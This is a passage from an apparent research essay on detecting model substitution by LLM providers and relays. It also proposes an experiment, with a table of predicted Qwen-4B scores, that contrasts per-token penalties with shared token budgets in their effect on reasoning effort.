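Cai and colleagues say a stronger test is possible with *log probabilities*, the model's own figures for how likely each token was. But in March 2025, four of the eleven providers they surveyed didn't disclose them. Cryptographic proofs would verify the computation conclusively, but producing them still takes too much computation for large models. Cai and colleagues therefore suggest secure hardware that can certify which program it is running, though this requires the provider's cooperation.

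*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) presents a newer test for relays, which are services that pass customers' requests to models run by others. The auditor builds a reference fingerprint for each advertised model and checks whether the relay's outputs match it. The main benchmark covers 16 models from 10 families and includes swaps between and within families. A separate measurement estimates the share of requests diverted when a relay mixes genuine and substitute answers. The paper also considers relays that override the model's configuration. This matters for reasoning models because a provider could save money by serving the right model with less reasoning than the customer paid for.

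Tests on known substitutions measure how accurately a method detects them, not how many commercial providers cheat. Even a confirmed substitution wouldn't prove that a limited computing budget was the cause. A provider with idle machines also saves money by using a cheaper model, and in that case the single-problem calculation applies. Cai and colleagues mention that a provider under heavy load may reroute requests to a less busy model, a motive that fits a binding budget better. An auditor could look for this by sending the same queries at busy and quiet times. More mismatches at busy times would suggest a shortage of capacity.

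### An experiment that would test the parallel directly

The experiment should use the same model, problems and reliable grader throughout, and vary only the price of tokens, the shared budget and the reward for a right answer. The model should produce both careful and quick answers from the start, since training can't reinforce a strategy that never appears. The experimenter would first measure the accuracy and length of both kinds of answer, then calculate which should earn more under each arrangement.

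The table gives the predictions for the Qwen-4B figures, assuming accuracy and length in each mode stay the same (own calculation). The shared budget of 8,728 tokens covers one careful answer or four quick ones, and unanswered questions score zero.

| How tokens count | Careful work | Quick answers | If a right answer earns 2 instead of 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free | 0.77 | 0.53 | 1.54 against 1.06 |
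| 0.00005 off per token | 0.33 | 0.43 | 1.11 against 0.96 |
| 8,728 tokens for four problems | 0.77 | 2.12 | 1.54 against 4.24 |
| The same, with 1 off per wrong answer | 0.54 | 0.24 | 1.31 against 2.36 |

The decisive comparison is between the second and third rows. Doubling the reward for a right answer should move the model from quick back to careful work when there is a price per token, but should make no difference when the budget is shared. If the model becomes less accurate in both cases and doubling the reward helps equally in both, the theory's explanation is wrong.

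The training algorithm must not divide rewards by their spread, because that could hide the effect of doubling them. Each arrangement needs several runs with different random seeds. After training, every model should take the same test with no penalty for using tokens and no shared budget, to check whether quick work has become a habit. The results should list easy and hard problems separately, because an average over mostly easy problems could hide a large loss on the hard ones.

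Existing studies cover parts of this experiment. Arora and Zanette, *Implicit Compression Regularization* and *COLLATOR* varied the penalty per token while keeping the grader the same, and their largest penalties reduced accuracy the most. Yang and colleagues trained models under a shared budget, and the two benchmarks from August 2026 test finished models under one. None of these studies was designed to double the reward for correct answers under both a per-token penalty and a shared budget, so they can't show whether the two kinds of pressure differ as the theory predicts.
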